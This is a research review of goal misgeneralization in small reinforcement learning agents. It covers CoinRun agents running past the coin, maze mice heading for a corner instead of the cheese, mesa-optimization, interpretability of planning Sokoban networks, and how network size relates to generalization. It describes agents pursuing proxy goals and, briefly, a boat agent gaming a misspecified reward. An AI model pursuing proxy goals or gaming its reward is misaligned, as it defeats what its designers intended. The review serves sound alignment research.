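# Network capacity and the goals that small reinforcement learning agents learn

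## What it means for a small agent to learn the wrong goal

Goal misgeneralization is a failure of machine learning in which a trained system stays competent in situations it never met during training but pursues something other than what the training rewarded. The standard example is an agent that plays CoinRun, a simple platform game in which it starts at the left end of a level and earns a reward only by reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained the agent on levels where the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall, then tested it on levels where the coin could be anywhere within reach. The agent still got past obstacles and enemies, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. In an earlier account of the same work, *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, jbkjr and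 Langosco (2021) reported that the agent picked up the coin only when it happened to run or jump into it.

The reward was correct, since the agent received it only for reaching the coin. But on the training levels, two goals fit that reward equally well. Reaching the coin is the intended goal, meaning the one the training reward is given for. Running to the right-hand end is a proxy goal, meaning one that earns the same reward on the training levels but leads to different behavior on levels where the two goals conflict.

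### The games

CoinRun belongs to the Procgen Benchmark, a suite of 16 games that Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues built at OpenAI to test how well agents cope with unfamiliar levels (*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, 2020). A program generates each level of a game, choosing its layout, its graphics, and where and when objects appear, so the supply of new levels is practically endless. Every game shows the agent a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels and accepts the same 15 actions. The paper *CoinRun* (2023) describes fixed hazards, such as lava, and moving ones, such as monsters. Touching either kind ends the level, as does reaching 1,000 time steps.

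The other main game here is Maze, in which a mouse looks for cheese. Procgen normally puts the cheese at a random spot. Langosco and colleagues kept it in the upper right corner during training and then restored the random placement. The mouse went to the corner and ignored the cheese.

Another version removed position as a cue. The reward in training was a yellow diagonal line, placed at random, and the test offered a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. The mouse usually went for the gem, so it followed colour over shape. Whether that counts as a mistake depends on what the designer intended, because the training reward fit either colour or shape as the goal. In CoinRun, by contrast, the same reward applies in training and in the test, and the agent clearly fails to collect it.

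### How the agents learn

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and reward. At each step the agent observes the screen image and takes an action, and the game returns a new observation and sometimes a reward. The policy maps observations to actions. In these studies it is a neural network that gives each available action a probability. Training adjusts the network to raise the expected return, the sum of future rewards, each discounted by a factor of γ for every step of delay. Langosco and colleagues set γ to 0.999, so a coin 100 steps away counts for about 90 percent of its value.

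They used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). They ran it as an actor-critic method, which trains two functions together. The actor is the policy, and the critic estimates the value of the current situation, which is the return the agent can expect from there on. Comparing what followed an action with the critic's estimate gives the action's advantage, A, which is positive when things went better than expected.

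PPO alternates between playing and adjusting. The current policy plays many copies of the game for a fixed number of steps, and the algorithm computes an advantage for each action taken. It then makes several passes over this record, raising the probability of actions with a positive advantage and lowering the probability of the rest. Reusing one record in this way can wreck a policy by changing it too much at once. PPO therefore removes the incentive for large changes. If r is the new probability of an action divided by its old probability, the algorithm maximises the average of

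min( r·A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A ),

where "clip" holds r between the two limits and ε is a small number such as 0.2. Suppose an action with a positive advantage had a probability of 0.50. Raising it to 0.60 improves the objective, and raising it further gains nothing.

This procedure doesn't specify a goal. On a training level of CoinRun, a step toward the coin is also a step toward the right-hand wall, and it has the same advantage whichever way it is described. PPO makes the step more likely, but this doesn't settle whether the agent will head for the coin or the wall when the two are apart.

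The critic's value estimates don't establish which goal the agent has learned either. In these agents, the actor and critic are two outputs of one shared network, and jbkjr and Langosco point out that the agent does not use the value estimate to choose its actions. The actor can take actions that lead to states to which the critic assigns a low value.

### The network, and how small it is

The shared part is a convolutional network, the usual kind for images. It slides small filters across the picture, and each filter produces a map, called a channel, of where some pattern occurs. Later layers filter those maps in turn, which can combine edges into objects and objects into arrangements. The design is named after IMPALA, a training system that Lasse Espeholt and colleagues published in 2018.

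*Impoola* (Trumpp, Schäfftlein and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard IMPALA network as 15 layers in three blocks. Each block starts with a convolution and a pooling step that shrinks the feature maps. Two residual units follow, each with two convolutions and a shortcut that adds the unit's input to its output. A final fully connected layer reduces the output to 256 numbers, from which the heads compute the action probabilities and the value. Langosco and colleagues left out the original design's recurrent part, which gives a network memory, and fed in one frame at a time, so each action depends only on the current image.

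Researchers usually measure a network's size by its number of parameters, the values set during training. The standard IMPALA network has 626,256 parameters for a 64 by 64 image. The agents in the goal experiments are larger. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied the internals of one of the Maze agents in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* and reported that it has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers. It is larger partly because it is wider, with 128 channels in its second block compared with 32 in the standard network. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained maze agents with 4.8 million parameters.

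So "small" means a few million parameters. Gopher, a DeepMind language model from 2021, has 280 billion, about 80,000 times as many as the Maze agent. Among agents this small, though, parameter count is a rough guide to what a network can do. Brown and Young's agents have the most parameters of the three, but they use an older design with only three convolutional layers, and about 4.7 million of their 4.8 million parameters are in one fully connected layer. The Maze agent has fewer parameters but five times as many convolutional layers.

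### Three neighbouring problems

An agent can also fail in a new setting because it no longer acts competently, which is called capability misgeneralization. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) shows both failures in a single agent. The agent moves through a three-dimensional world and earns reward for visiting coloured spheres in the right order, which changes from episode to episode. In training, a partner bot that knows the order goes ahead, and the agent learns to follow it. When the experimenters turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. When they left the view alone and swapped in a partner that visits the spheres in a wrong order, the agent steered capably round the obstacles and kept following its partner, even though it could observe its past reward. Its competence made the outcome worse, because following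 the bad partner earned a heavily negative score, while doing nothing would usually have earned 0 or 1.

Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization as behaviour that looks goal-directed but earns little reward in the new setting. Shah and colleagues add that the agent must also be able to achieve the intended goal there. If an agent heads smoothly for the wall but could not have reached the coin, they would attribute the failure to a lack of capability. The stricter definition seems better, because otherwise we might blame the agent's goal when the coin was simply too hard to reach.

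Reward misspecification is a fault in the reward itself, which encourages something other than what the designer wanted. The usual example is CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. The designers wanted the boat to finish the race, but the score came from hitting targets along the course. An agent trained on the score circled in a lagoon, hitting the same targets again and again, and did very well by that reward. Langosco and colleagues distinguish reward misspecification from goal misgeneralization by how the unwanted behaviour scores on the training reward. It scores highly under reward misspecification but poorly under goal misgeneralization, as when the CoinRun agent runs past the coin and gets no reward.

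*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) coined the term "mesa-optimization" for the case where training produces a network that is itself an optimizer, meaning that it searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on some objective it represents internally. A network that learned to predict the results of several routes through a maze and pick the best would be a mesa-optimizer. Producing a good result is not enough, because the term refers to what happens inside the network. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a bottle cap, which keeps water in the bottle but runs no search, since its designer did the searching.

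Behaviour alone cannot show whether an agent is comparing ways to reach a goal or following a learned rule. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that is rewarded for reaching the door in mazes where every door is red. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects, it may head reliably for the red objects. It might do so by comparing routes to them, or by following a rule to turn towards red whenever red is in view. Similarly, the rule "go right, and jump when something is in the way" would account for much of what the CoinRun agent does. Langosco and colleagues say that their work does not demonstrate mesa-optimization and that goal misgeneralization can occur without it, though they concede that the distinction would disappear under a broad enough definition of mesa-optimization.

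Here, "goal" describes an agent's behaviour unless there is evidence of something more. Shah and colleagues do not require the model to represent its goal or to want to pursue it. Saying that an agent has an "internal objective" is a stronger claim, because it means that a goal represented inside the network drives the agent's choices. That claim needs evidence from inside the network, such as the channels Mini and colleagues found that track the position of the cheese.

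### Two conditions, and why they do not settle the outcome

Langosco and colleagues propose two necessary conditions for goal misgeneralization. One is that the training levels vary enough to teach robust skill. Without that variety, an agent tends to memorise sequences of actions and fails in new levels without competently pursuing any goal. Cobbe and colleagues found that agents overfitted strongly to small sets of levels in almost every Procgen game, and that it could take as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between scores on familiar and unfamiliar ones. Langosco and colleagues trained their agents on 100,000 levels.

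The other condition is that some proxy goal correlates with reward in training but diverges from it in the test. This almost follows from the definition. The agent did well in training, so whatever it appears to pursue must have correlated with reward there.

Neither condition explains why the agent learns the proxy. An agent that learned to chase the coin would have trained on the same varied levels, with the same proxy available, and earned the same reward. Shah and colleagues note that two settings of a network's parameters can do equally well on the training data but differ on the test data, and that which one training finds depends on the model's inductive biases and on random effects such as the initial parameters. An inductive bias is a built-in tendency to reach some solutions sooner than others when the data allow several. The conditions also rule out little because, as Langosco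 and colleagues observe, almost every real problem needs varied training, and complex environments are full of proxies.

They expect training to favour proxies that are easier to learn than the intended goal, and suggest that a proxy may be easier because it rests on simpler features or because it is useful more often along the way. For CoinRun, jbkjr and Langosco guess that the agent learns to run right because moving as far right as possible is a simple pattern of action that doesn't require the policy to locate a coin. To illustrate the second way, Langosco and colleagues built a game called Keys and Chests, in which the agent earns reward for opening chests and each chest uses up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting keys was nearly always worthwhile. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent went out of its way to gather keys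 it could never use. Both explanations are plausible, but they were made after the fact, and neither provides a measure of "easier" that would have predicted the result.

Mini and colleagues studied a maze agent whose training met both conditions. During training, the cheese was always in a five-by-five region at the upper right. In some new mazes, the agent went to the cheese, which fits the intended goal. In others, the same network headed for the corner, which fits the proxy. Features such as the distance from the cheese to the corner helped predict which it would do.

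### What might tip the balance

Several factors could determine which of the two goals an agent learns. Network capacity, meaning how rich a set of functions the network can represent and learn, matters if more of it makes either the intended goal or the proxy easier to learn. Training diversity matters because pursuing the two goals can earn different rewards on levels that separate the coin from the wall, which Langosco and colleagues mixed into training in varying proportions. Selection pressure is how strongly and for how long training favours policies with the intended goal over policies with the proxy. Chance also plays a role because each run has random initial parameters and random experience. When an agent trains in stages, the order of training matters too, since Brown and Young found that goals from an early stage can persist through later training on a different goal.

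Experimenters have varied diversity and selection pressure directly and recorded which goal the agents pursued. Most of what is known about network size, however, comes from studies with another purpose. Cobbe and colleagues, for example, compared networks of several widths on Procgen, but they measured how much reward the agents earned on levels where the coin was in its usual place.

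## How researchers tell which goal an agent has learned

The simplest way to find out which goal an agent has learned is to test it on levels where the candidate goals are in different places and count how often it goes to each. In CoinRun, that means counting how often the agent reaches the end of a test level without collecting the coin. An agent that ignores the coin will still run into some coins by accident, so Langosco and colleagues worked out a baseline for how often a policy would collect the coin if it couldn't see it. Agents that had trained only with the coin at the end of the level missed it less often than this baseline policy would, so the coin had some influence on them.

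Counting misses is not enough to identify an agent's goal, because a policy that moves at random also misses most coins. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues therefore tested competence separately by counting how often the agent died or got stuck on levels with the coin in its usual place. They also wanted a general definition that doesn't depend on whether the agent looks purposeful to an observer.

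### Agents and devices

That definition uses a test that Laurent Orseau and colleagues proposed in 2018. The test compares two kinds of explanation for a policy's behavior. In the first, the policy is an "agent", which acts to achieve some goal. In the second, it is a "device", which responds to its observations in a fixed way that nobody has optimized for a goal.

The evidence is a trajectory, written τ, which is the sequence of states and actions in one episode. To score the agent explanation, one takes every reward function R that the policy might be pursuing, works out how probable the trajectory would be for a policy pursuing R, and averages the results. The average gives each R a weight, η(R), for how plausible it was beforehand. The device explanation gets the same treatment, with fixed policies d in place of reward functions:

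p_agent(τ) = Σ η(R) · p(τ | R), summed over all R

p_device(τ) = Σ η(d) · p(τ | d), summed over all d

By Langosco and colleagues' definition, a policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if it earns little reward in the new environment and its trajectories there are, on average, more probable under the mixture p_agent than under the mixture p_device. Researchers can then use the same quantities to infer which goal the policy is pursuing, because the probability of each R given a trajectory τ is proportional to p(τ | R) · η(R).

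They tested the definition on a grid of 20 by 20 squares, where the possible goals are the squares the policy can reach, plus "wherever the goal really is". A device here is a small table that gives one action for each kind of cell it might be facing, such as a wall or an empty square. Both explanations allow for some random moves, and the calculation averages over every rate of randomness.

One of Langosco and colleagues' test cases imitates the mouse that runs to the corner. The goal has moved, but the policy takes the shortest path to the square where it used to be. The negative logarithm of the trajectory's probability is 14.1 under the agent mixture and 30 under the device mixture. A smaller number means a more probable trajectory, so the agent mixture makes this one about 8 million times as probable (e to the power 15.9, taking the logarithms as natural). The gap is this large even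 though the agent mixture divides its probability among as many as 400 squares, which adds at most about 6 to its number. If agents and devices were equally likely beforehand, the policy is almost certainly an agent, and Langosco and colleagues give the probability as 0.9999. The policy also ends up on the wrong square and earns no reward, so it meets both parts of the definition.

For comparison, they built a case of capability failure, a policy that has memorised one route and moves at random until it reaches that route. Its figures are 72 for the agent mixture and 69 for the device mixture, and the probability that it is an agent is only 0.07. A robust policy, which always goes to the real goal, has figures of 10.5 for the agent mixture and 30.5 for the device mixture, and its probability of being an agent is 0.9999, the same as the misgeneralizing policy's. So the mixtures separate competent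 policies from incompetent ones, but the reward is needed to tell whether a competent policy has the right goal.

The experimenters generated these trajectories from hand-written rules, not trained networks. The definition sorted these clear cases correctly, but nobody has applied it to the CoinRun agent, because the sums become intractable in a large environment. The most faithful way to get p(τ | R) would be to train a fresh agent on every candidate reward function and see how often it produced the trajectory. The device side is no easier to calculate. It requires averaging over all tables that assign an action to every possible image, and even one such table would be too large to write down, because a CoinRun image consists of 12,288 numbers, each with 256 possible values. Langosco and colleagues add that it is generally hard to define a useful prior over objectives. In the grid they could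 treat all squares alike, but in CoinRun there is no obvious way to weight "reach the coin" against "touch a tall wall that faces left".

### Which proxy the CoinRun agent follows

Langosco and colleagues instead tested particular proxies against each other in CoinRun. An agent that runs past the coin might be moving right, or it might be heading for the wall that stood next to the coin in every training level. Ordinary test levels don't distinguish these goals because the wall is at the right-hand end.

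Researchers first compared the critic's value estimates on 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a coin in view. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. They also mapped how strongly each pixel affected the estimate, and the end wall stood out at least as much as the coin. The maps are weaker evidence because the direction of an effect was often hard to interpret, and the coin may still have mattered a little. But both results suggest that the critic had learned to value the wall.

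To test the actor, the researchers let the agent pass through the end wall. An agent whose goal was the wall should stop there, or come back after overshooting. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. With no exceptions, the true rate of exceptions is probably below 3 percent. In a typical episode, meanwhile, the critic's estimate was highest when the agent was just to the left of the wall.

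The actor and critic therefore learned different proxies. The actor's behaviour fits "move right", and the critic's estimates fit "be at the wall". Training didn't correct this mismatch because moving right also led to the wall, and the agent couldn't get past the wall in any training level. When the wall no longer blocks the way, the actor keeps moving right.

Langosco and colleagues point out that an actor could learn a proxy even if the critic had learned the true value of every situation. Correcting the critic therefore might not correct the agent.

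The permeable wall test rules out one description of the actor's goal, but it doesn't show whether "move right" is an internal objective or only a learned rule. Richer behavioural tests can identify more precisely what an agent pursues. For example, researchers can have the agent choose between pairs of goals, then rank the goals with Elo scores, which are also used to rate chess players. But these tests can't distinguish an internal objective from a learned rule either.

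### Inside the maze network

Mini and colleagues looked for the goal inside the network. They used maze agents from Langosco and colleagues, who had trained 15 of them, each with the cheese placed in a different-sized region at the top right of the maze. The regions ranged from a single square to 15 by 15 squares, and Mini and colleagues concentrated on the agent trained with the five-by-five region.

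The researchers first studied how the mouse behaved in mazes where the cheese lay outside the corner region, so that it had to choose between the cheese and the corner. Each of these mazes has a "decision square", where the routes to the two split. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4 percent of 5,239 such mazes, so even this standard example of goal misgeneralization usually achieved the intended goal when the two conflicted. A statistical model that used three distances predicted the outcome correctly in 82.4 percent of mazes, compared with 71.4 percent for always guessing "cheese". One of these, the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese, improved predictions even after the researchers accounted for the number of steps to the cheese. Straight-line distance is of no use for judging the length of a route between walls, so its influence suggests that the mouse is drawn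 to cheese that looks close.

They then examined a layer about halfway through the network. This layer has 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of numbers, called activations, laid out like the maze. They looked at these grids while moving the cheese and found 11 channels whose activations followed it. In channel 55, for example, the positive values appeared where the cheese was.

A channel can follow the cheese without affecting what the mouse does, so researchers tested the 11 channels that follow the cheese by running the network on one maze and replacing those channels' activations with their values from another. The swap changed the most probable action at the decision square in 40 percent of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the second maze, but in only 11 percent when it was in the same place. The channels therefore influence the mouse mainly by carrying the position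 of the cheese. They also carry something else, since the swap sometimes changed the action even when the cheese was in the same place. Changing the channels often isn't enough to change the decision, as the most probable action stayed the same in 60 percent of cases where the cheese was in a different place.

The researchers also edited activations by hand. Raising just one of the layer's 32,768 activations, in channel 55, to +5.5 was often enough to send the mouse past the real cheese to the corresponding part of the maze. This didn't work everywhere, and it worked less well for targets further from the path to the top right corner. They measured the effect as the geometric mean of the probabilities of the correct actions along the path to the target, which makes long and short paths comparable. In 13 by 13 mazes, the average was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 alone and 0.695 when they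 edited all 11 channels. On a ten-step path, those averages give the mouse about a 1 percent and just under a 3 percent chance, respectively, of walking straight to the target. Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese that the researchers did not find.

To isolate the effect of the cheese, the researchers subtracted the network's activations for a maze without cheese from those for the same maze with cheese. Removing this "cheese vector" from the network made the mouse much less likely to turn towards the cheese, though adding an extra copy had no effect. They had less success with the proxy goal, the top right corner. They built a "top-right vector" in a similar way, by comparing mazes in which the reachable top right point was higher or lower. Adding it made the mouse more likely to head for the corner,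 but subtracting it did not make this less likely, so the vector doesn't capture whatever normally sends the mouse there.

The clearest representation the researchers found was of the intended goal, the cheese. This network represents the cheese in at least 11 channels and still sometimes goes to the corner instead. At least in this case, the failure lies in how the network turns what it represents into a choice, rather than in a lack of room to represent the cheese.

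A follow-up analysis of the same network looked for that step in the last convolutional layer. It compared two mazes that differed in a single piece of wall, which determined whether the mouse had to go up or right to reach the cheese. Channel 121's activation differed strongly between them. When the cheese was in the training region and the channel's total activation was above 30, the way to the cheese was almost always up, and the mouse went up. When the cheese was elsewhere, a total above 30 still went with a move up in 95 percent of 1,000 mazes, but the cheese was usually in another direction. Channel 73 behaved the same way for moves to the right.

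To check that the channel contributed to the failure, researchers altered its values in 1,000 smaller mazes with the cheese in the bottom right corner. The mouse then found the cheese in 52 percent of them, up from 40 percent. The channel accounts for part of the problem, but the mouse still failed in almost half of the mazes. This is consistent with a network in which many components each favor a direction, some in response to the cheese and others in response to the way to the corner, and the mouse moves in the direction with the most total support. If so, the network has no single goal that is right or wrong. Nothing in this explanation suggests that the network works out where a route leads before taking it.

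### Agents that plan

The best evidence that a small agent can do so comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make a level impossible to finish. In the versions studied here, the playable area is 8 by 8 squares and there are four boxes. The agent gets 10 points for finishing a level and 1 point for each box it pushes onto a target. It loses 1 point for each box it pushes off a target and a small amount for every step.

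In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next, to play this game. Their design, called DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM), is a stack of convolutional layers with memory, and the network can run through the stack several times before each move. DRC(3,3) has three layers and runs through them three times. The training was model-free, so the designers supplied neither a simulator of the game nor a search procedure. After a billion steps of training, DRC(3,3) solved 99 percent of new levels.

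Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour, including whether an agent did better with more time to compute. They made trained agents stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level, which gave the network more computation but no new information. On harder levels than those in training, this raised the share solved by about 5 percentage points. A simpler recurrent network without the convolutional structure did not improve. This is good evidence of computation that builds up over time, but it doesn't show what the network computes.

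Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the agent's plan inside its network. They used linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a chosen piece of information from a network's activations. For each square of the board, one probe predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it, if at all, and another predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it. Both performed far better than probes given only the board. When the researchers drew the predictions as arrows, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The predictions became more accurate when the network had more time to compute, and in some levels the network replaced a flawed route with another.

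Bush and colleagues also used the probes to change the agent's plan. They designed levels with a short route and a long one, then added the probes' directions to the network's activations to cancel the short route and mark the start of the long one. When the edits targeted the agent's own route, it took the long way in 90 to 99 percent of trials, depending on which layer was edited. When they targeted a box's route, they succeeded in 56 to 81 percent. Random edits of the same size succeeded in at most about a third of trials.

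Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained their own DRC(3,3) at the research organisation FAR AI and ran similar tests on difficult standard levels. Their probe for box movements predicted more than 90 percent of the movements 50 steps ahead. Editing the activations to change the probe's prediction changed the agent's action to match in 49 percent of cases, or 83 percent when they counted success in any alternative direction that didn't get the box stuck. Their probe for the agent's own movements was also fairly accurate, scoring 72 out of 100 against 86 for the box probe, but edits based on it worked only 7 percent of the time. The editing experiments matter because information that a probe can read from a network may play little part in the network's decisions.

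The agent sometimes walked in a circle at the start of a level without touching a box, apparently to gain time to plan. The plan inside the network changed faster during these circles than at other times, and making the agent stand still for six steps beforehand removed about three quarters of the early circles. Because each wasted step reduced its reward, an observer who saw only the behaviour might have put the circles down to incompetence or an odd goal.

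### Whether the planner has an objective of its own

An agent can form a plan without searching. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues found no representation of a plan's value in their network, so they concluded, with low confidence, that it did not generate several plans and choose the one with the highest value. The FAR AI group reached a different conclusion in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), which traced much of the mechanism through the network's weights.

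They found that the network stores its plan in channels that each stand for a direction. A high value on a square in a "right" channel means a box on that square will go right. The network first marks a few squares next to the boxes and targets. Its filters then extend these marks into paths one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, until the paths meet. If a path hits a wall, a negative value appears there and spreads back along the path, erasing it so another path can form. When two paths compete for the same box, each suppresses the other, and the one with the stronger activation remains.

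Several experiments support this account. When the researchers erased the contents of the 59 channels that hold paths, the share of levels solved fell by 58 percent, compared with 11 percent for the other 37 channels. In one test level, when they blocked the negative values at walls, the network could no longer abandon a bad path and planned a route through the wall. Four more networks trained from different random starting points had the same main components.

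Taufeeque and colleagues describe the network as a mesa-optimizer, which seems fair because it generates alternative paths, drops those that fail and selects among the rest. It selects using activation strengths that spread from the targets and the walls. These strengths are less like an objective than the word suggests, but they determine which path the agent takes, and they favour paths that bring boxes to targets. Of the agents discussed here, this one comes closest to having an internal objective in the strict sense.

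That objective differs slightly from the reward. The reward includes a penalty of 0.1 per step, so a shorter path earns more, but the activation strengths don't record a path's length. The network usually finds the shorter path only because paths grow at a fixed speed and the shorter one tends to connect first. To show this, the researchers took a level with one route of 13 squares and another of 7, and planted both in the network's memory with two squares missing from each. The network chose the longer route. When three squares were missing from the longer route and two from the shorter, it chose the shorter. The critic probably takes length into account by counting the squares in the plan. If so, the actor and critic differ here, as they do in CoinRun.

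This divergence isn't goal misgeneralization. It is harmless, as Taufeeque and colleagues say, and it appeared only with an artificial memory. On ordinary levels the agent pursues what it is rewarded for. None of the Sokoban studies gave the agent a proxy to learn, for example by always placing the targets on the same side of the board. They show that a small network can learn to search for ways to reach a goal, but not whether it would do the same for a wrong goal.

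Knowing the mechanism also helps researchers tell a wrong goal from a lack of ability. The FAR AI network trained only on 10-by-10 boards, including the walls around the edge, and it fails on long zigzag levels larger than 15 by 15. The researchers found that on large boards the marks fade before the two ends of the path meet. Multiplying the relevant weights by 1.2 let the network solve zigzags of up to 25 by 25, so it had learned the right goal and failed because its plans were too short.

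### Planning and network size

Larger DRC networks generally play better. Guez and colleagues compared DRC(3,3) with DRC(1,1), which has one layer and runs through it once. After training on 10,000 levels, the larger network's success rate was 6.5 percentage points lower on new levels than on training levels, while the smaller one's was 33.5 points lower. When they added boxes, up to seven, the larger network's success rate fell by 3.5 percent and the smaller one's by 18.5 percent. But the larger network has about 300,000 more parameters and does about three times as much computation for each move, so the comparison doesn't separate the effects of parameters and computation.

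Size has a clearer effect on how well these networks plan than on whether they plan. Bush and colleagues examined DRC(1,9), which has a single layer that runs nine times and, according to Guez and colleagues, no more parameters than DRC(1,1). Its activations contained a plan, the plan improved with time, and edits to it redirected the agent. It solved 85 percent of new levels, compared with 94 percent for DRC(9,1), which has nine layers that run once. Extra thinking time improved results on harder levels by only 0.8 points for the single-layer network and 5.3 for the nine-layer one. Only these two can be compared fairly, because both trained for 100 million steps, while the DRC(3,3) in the same study, which solved 97 percent, trained for 250 million. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues reported similar results in DRC(1,1) itself. Both groups also found signs of a plan in a feedforward network,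 which has no memory, though Bush and colleagues call their evidence preliminary.

A higher parameter count does not necessarily make a network a planner. The FAR AI network has 1.29 million parameters, and about 0.8 million of them are in the final part, which turns the finished plan into an action. The part that does the planning has roughly half a million, a seventh as many as the whole maze network, in which nobody has found a comparable search. The two agents also differ in their game and architecture. An agent that fails to look ahead does badly in Sokoban, and the DRC design gives the agent memory and repeated computation for looking ahead. The maze agent sees one frame at a time and could earn full reward in training by following simpler cues.

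### What each method can establish

Researchers can identify a proxy from an agent's behaviour alone, using levels where the candidate goals would lead it to different places. A proxy here, as in the work on CoinRun, is a short description that predicts where the agent goes. Behaviour is also the only evidence that researchers can easily collect for hundreds of agents, so comparisons between networks of different sizes will mostly depend on it. Such a comparison could show that larger networks run to the wall less often, but not whether they represent the coin better than smaller networks do or just give it more weight.

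Deciding between those explanations requires experiments like those on the maze network, where researchers found activations that track a target and then changed them to see whether the agent's behaviour changed to match. If the behaviour changes as predicted, that is evidence that the network represents a target, but in the maze this happened only part of the time. Showing that an agent searches for ways to achieve an objective also requires finding the alternatives it considers and the mechanism that selects among them. Researchers have done this in detail for one architecture in one game, where the agent's objective was very nearly the intended one.

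## What happens when the network is made larger

No published study appears to have trained agents of several sizes and reported how often each size shows goal misgeneralization. The main experiments varied other things. Langosco and colleagues changed how often the coin moved in training and the size of the area where the cheese could appear. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) compared methods of choosing the training levels. Brown and Young trained 298 maze agents on different goal objects, but they used only one architecture and one training algorithm, which they list as a limitation.

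The choice of network may explain why two of these experiments had different results. Brown and Young trained agents to seek an object with a particular colour and shape. When offered objects that shared only one of these features with the target, the agents tended to follow shape, which the researchers attributed to the inductive biases of convolutional networks. In Langosco and colleagues' test with the yellow gem and the red line, the agent followed colour in 89 percent of 102 trials. Their network is much deeper than Brown and Young's, but the objects and mazes also differed, and Brown and Young's images had four times as many pixels, so the network may not be the reason.

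The evidence on network size comes instead from experiments on how well larger networks play unfamiliar levels and experiments on what they do when the reward is faulty.

### Size and competence on new levels

Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, introduced CoinRun to measure how well agents cope with new levels. They trained three networks on the same 500 levels and tested them on new ones. A plain network with three convolutional layers did worst, and the standard IMPALA network did better. An enlarged IMPALA network, with five residual blocks instead of three and twice as many channels, did best. The researchers noticed diminishing returns beyond that size.

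A year later, Cobbe and colleagues varied only the network's width. They multiplied the number of channels in every IMPALA layer by 1, 2 or 4, so the widest network had about 16 times as many parameters as the narrowest, and trained the networks on all 16 Procgen games. The wider networks needed less experience to learn, and after training on 500 levels they scored higher on new ones. The gains varied by game, and the averages come from three runs. The plain three-layer network almost completely failed to train on this more varied set of games.

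Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, covered a much wider range. They trained IMPALA networks with 1/64 to 8 times the default number of parameters on the Procgen games CoinRun, StarPilot and FruitBot. The maze agent that Mini and colleagues studied would be near the top of this range, since it has about 5.6 times as many parameters as the standard network.

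Raw game scores are a poor basis for comparing sizes because some points are harder to earn than others. In StarPilot, a shooting game, it takes some skill at aiming and dodging to average 5 or 10 points, but not much more to average 15 or 20. Hilton and colleagues therefore measured "intrinsic performance", which is the smallest amount of training computation that a network of any size would need to reach the same score. They found that it roughly follows a simple law:

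I^(−β) = (N_c / N)^(α_N) + (E_c / E)^(α_E)

Here I is intrinsic performance, N is the number of parameters and E is the number of steps the agent has played. The other symbols are positive constants that the researchers fitted to each game. Enlarging the network shrinks the first term on the right, and playing for longer shrinks the second. If an agent has played too little, the second term dominates and a larger network helps little. In the Procgen games, the best network size for a given amount of computation grew in proportion to that amount raised to a power between about 0.40 and 0.65. With ten times the computation, the best network is therefore 2.5 to 4.5 times as large, and the rest of the increase goes to longer play.

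In CoinRun, where each episode gives a reward of either 10 or 0, the ratio of failures to successes fell in proportion to I^(−0.40) in easy mode and I^(−0.48) in hard mode, where I is intrinsic performance. A tenfold rise in intrinsic performance thus cut the ratio by about 60 percent in easy mode and 67 percent in hard mode. Hilton and colleagues warn against relying on the precise exponents, partly because they did not tune the training separately for each amount of computation.

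These scores cannot show which goal the agents learned, because all three studies kept the coin in CoinRun in its usual place. Hilton and colleagues also measured return during training rather than on separate test levels. The falling failure ratio shows that agents with larger networks die or get stuck less often, but the ratio would fall in the same way if every agent had learned to run to the right.

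The scaling law also suggests a problem with comparing network sizes after a fixed number of steps. Hilton and colleagues estimate that an infinitely wide network would match their largest network's final StarPilot score in about half as many steps. If a large network and a small one pursue different goals after equal training, this may be because the large one has made more progress on the task.

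### More parameters without more ability

In the standard IMPALA network, 84 percent of the parameters are in the final fully connected layer. Trumpp and colleagues began to question this layer after a programming mistake cut it to a tiny fraction of its size and the agent still performed well. Their revised design, Impoola, averages each feature map to a single number before this layer. At twice the standard width, this reduces the network from 1.44 million parameters to 0.41 million. Across all 16 Procgen games, the largest Impoola network had 35 percent fewer parameters than IMPALA and scored 17 percent higher on new levels.

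Sharper images can also add parameters without adding much ability. In *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization*, Trumpp, Çağatan and colleagues (2026) trained both designs at three widths and five resolutions, from 48 by 48 pixels to 112 by 112. IMPALA's fully connected layer needs separate weights for every position in the feature maps, so going from 64 to 112 pixels roughly triples the layer's size. IMPALA mostly failed to use the extra detail, although it improved in the games' hard mode. Impoola has the same number of parameters at every resolution, and it performed 28 percent better than IMPALA with each design at its best settings. The largest gains came in games where the agent has to see small or distant objects.

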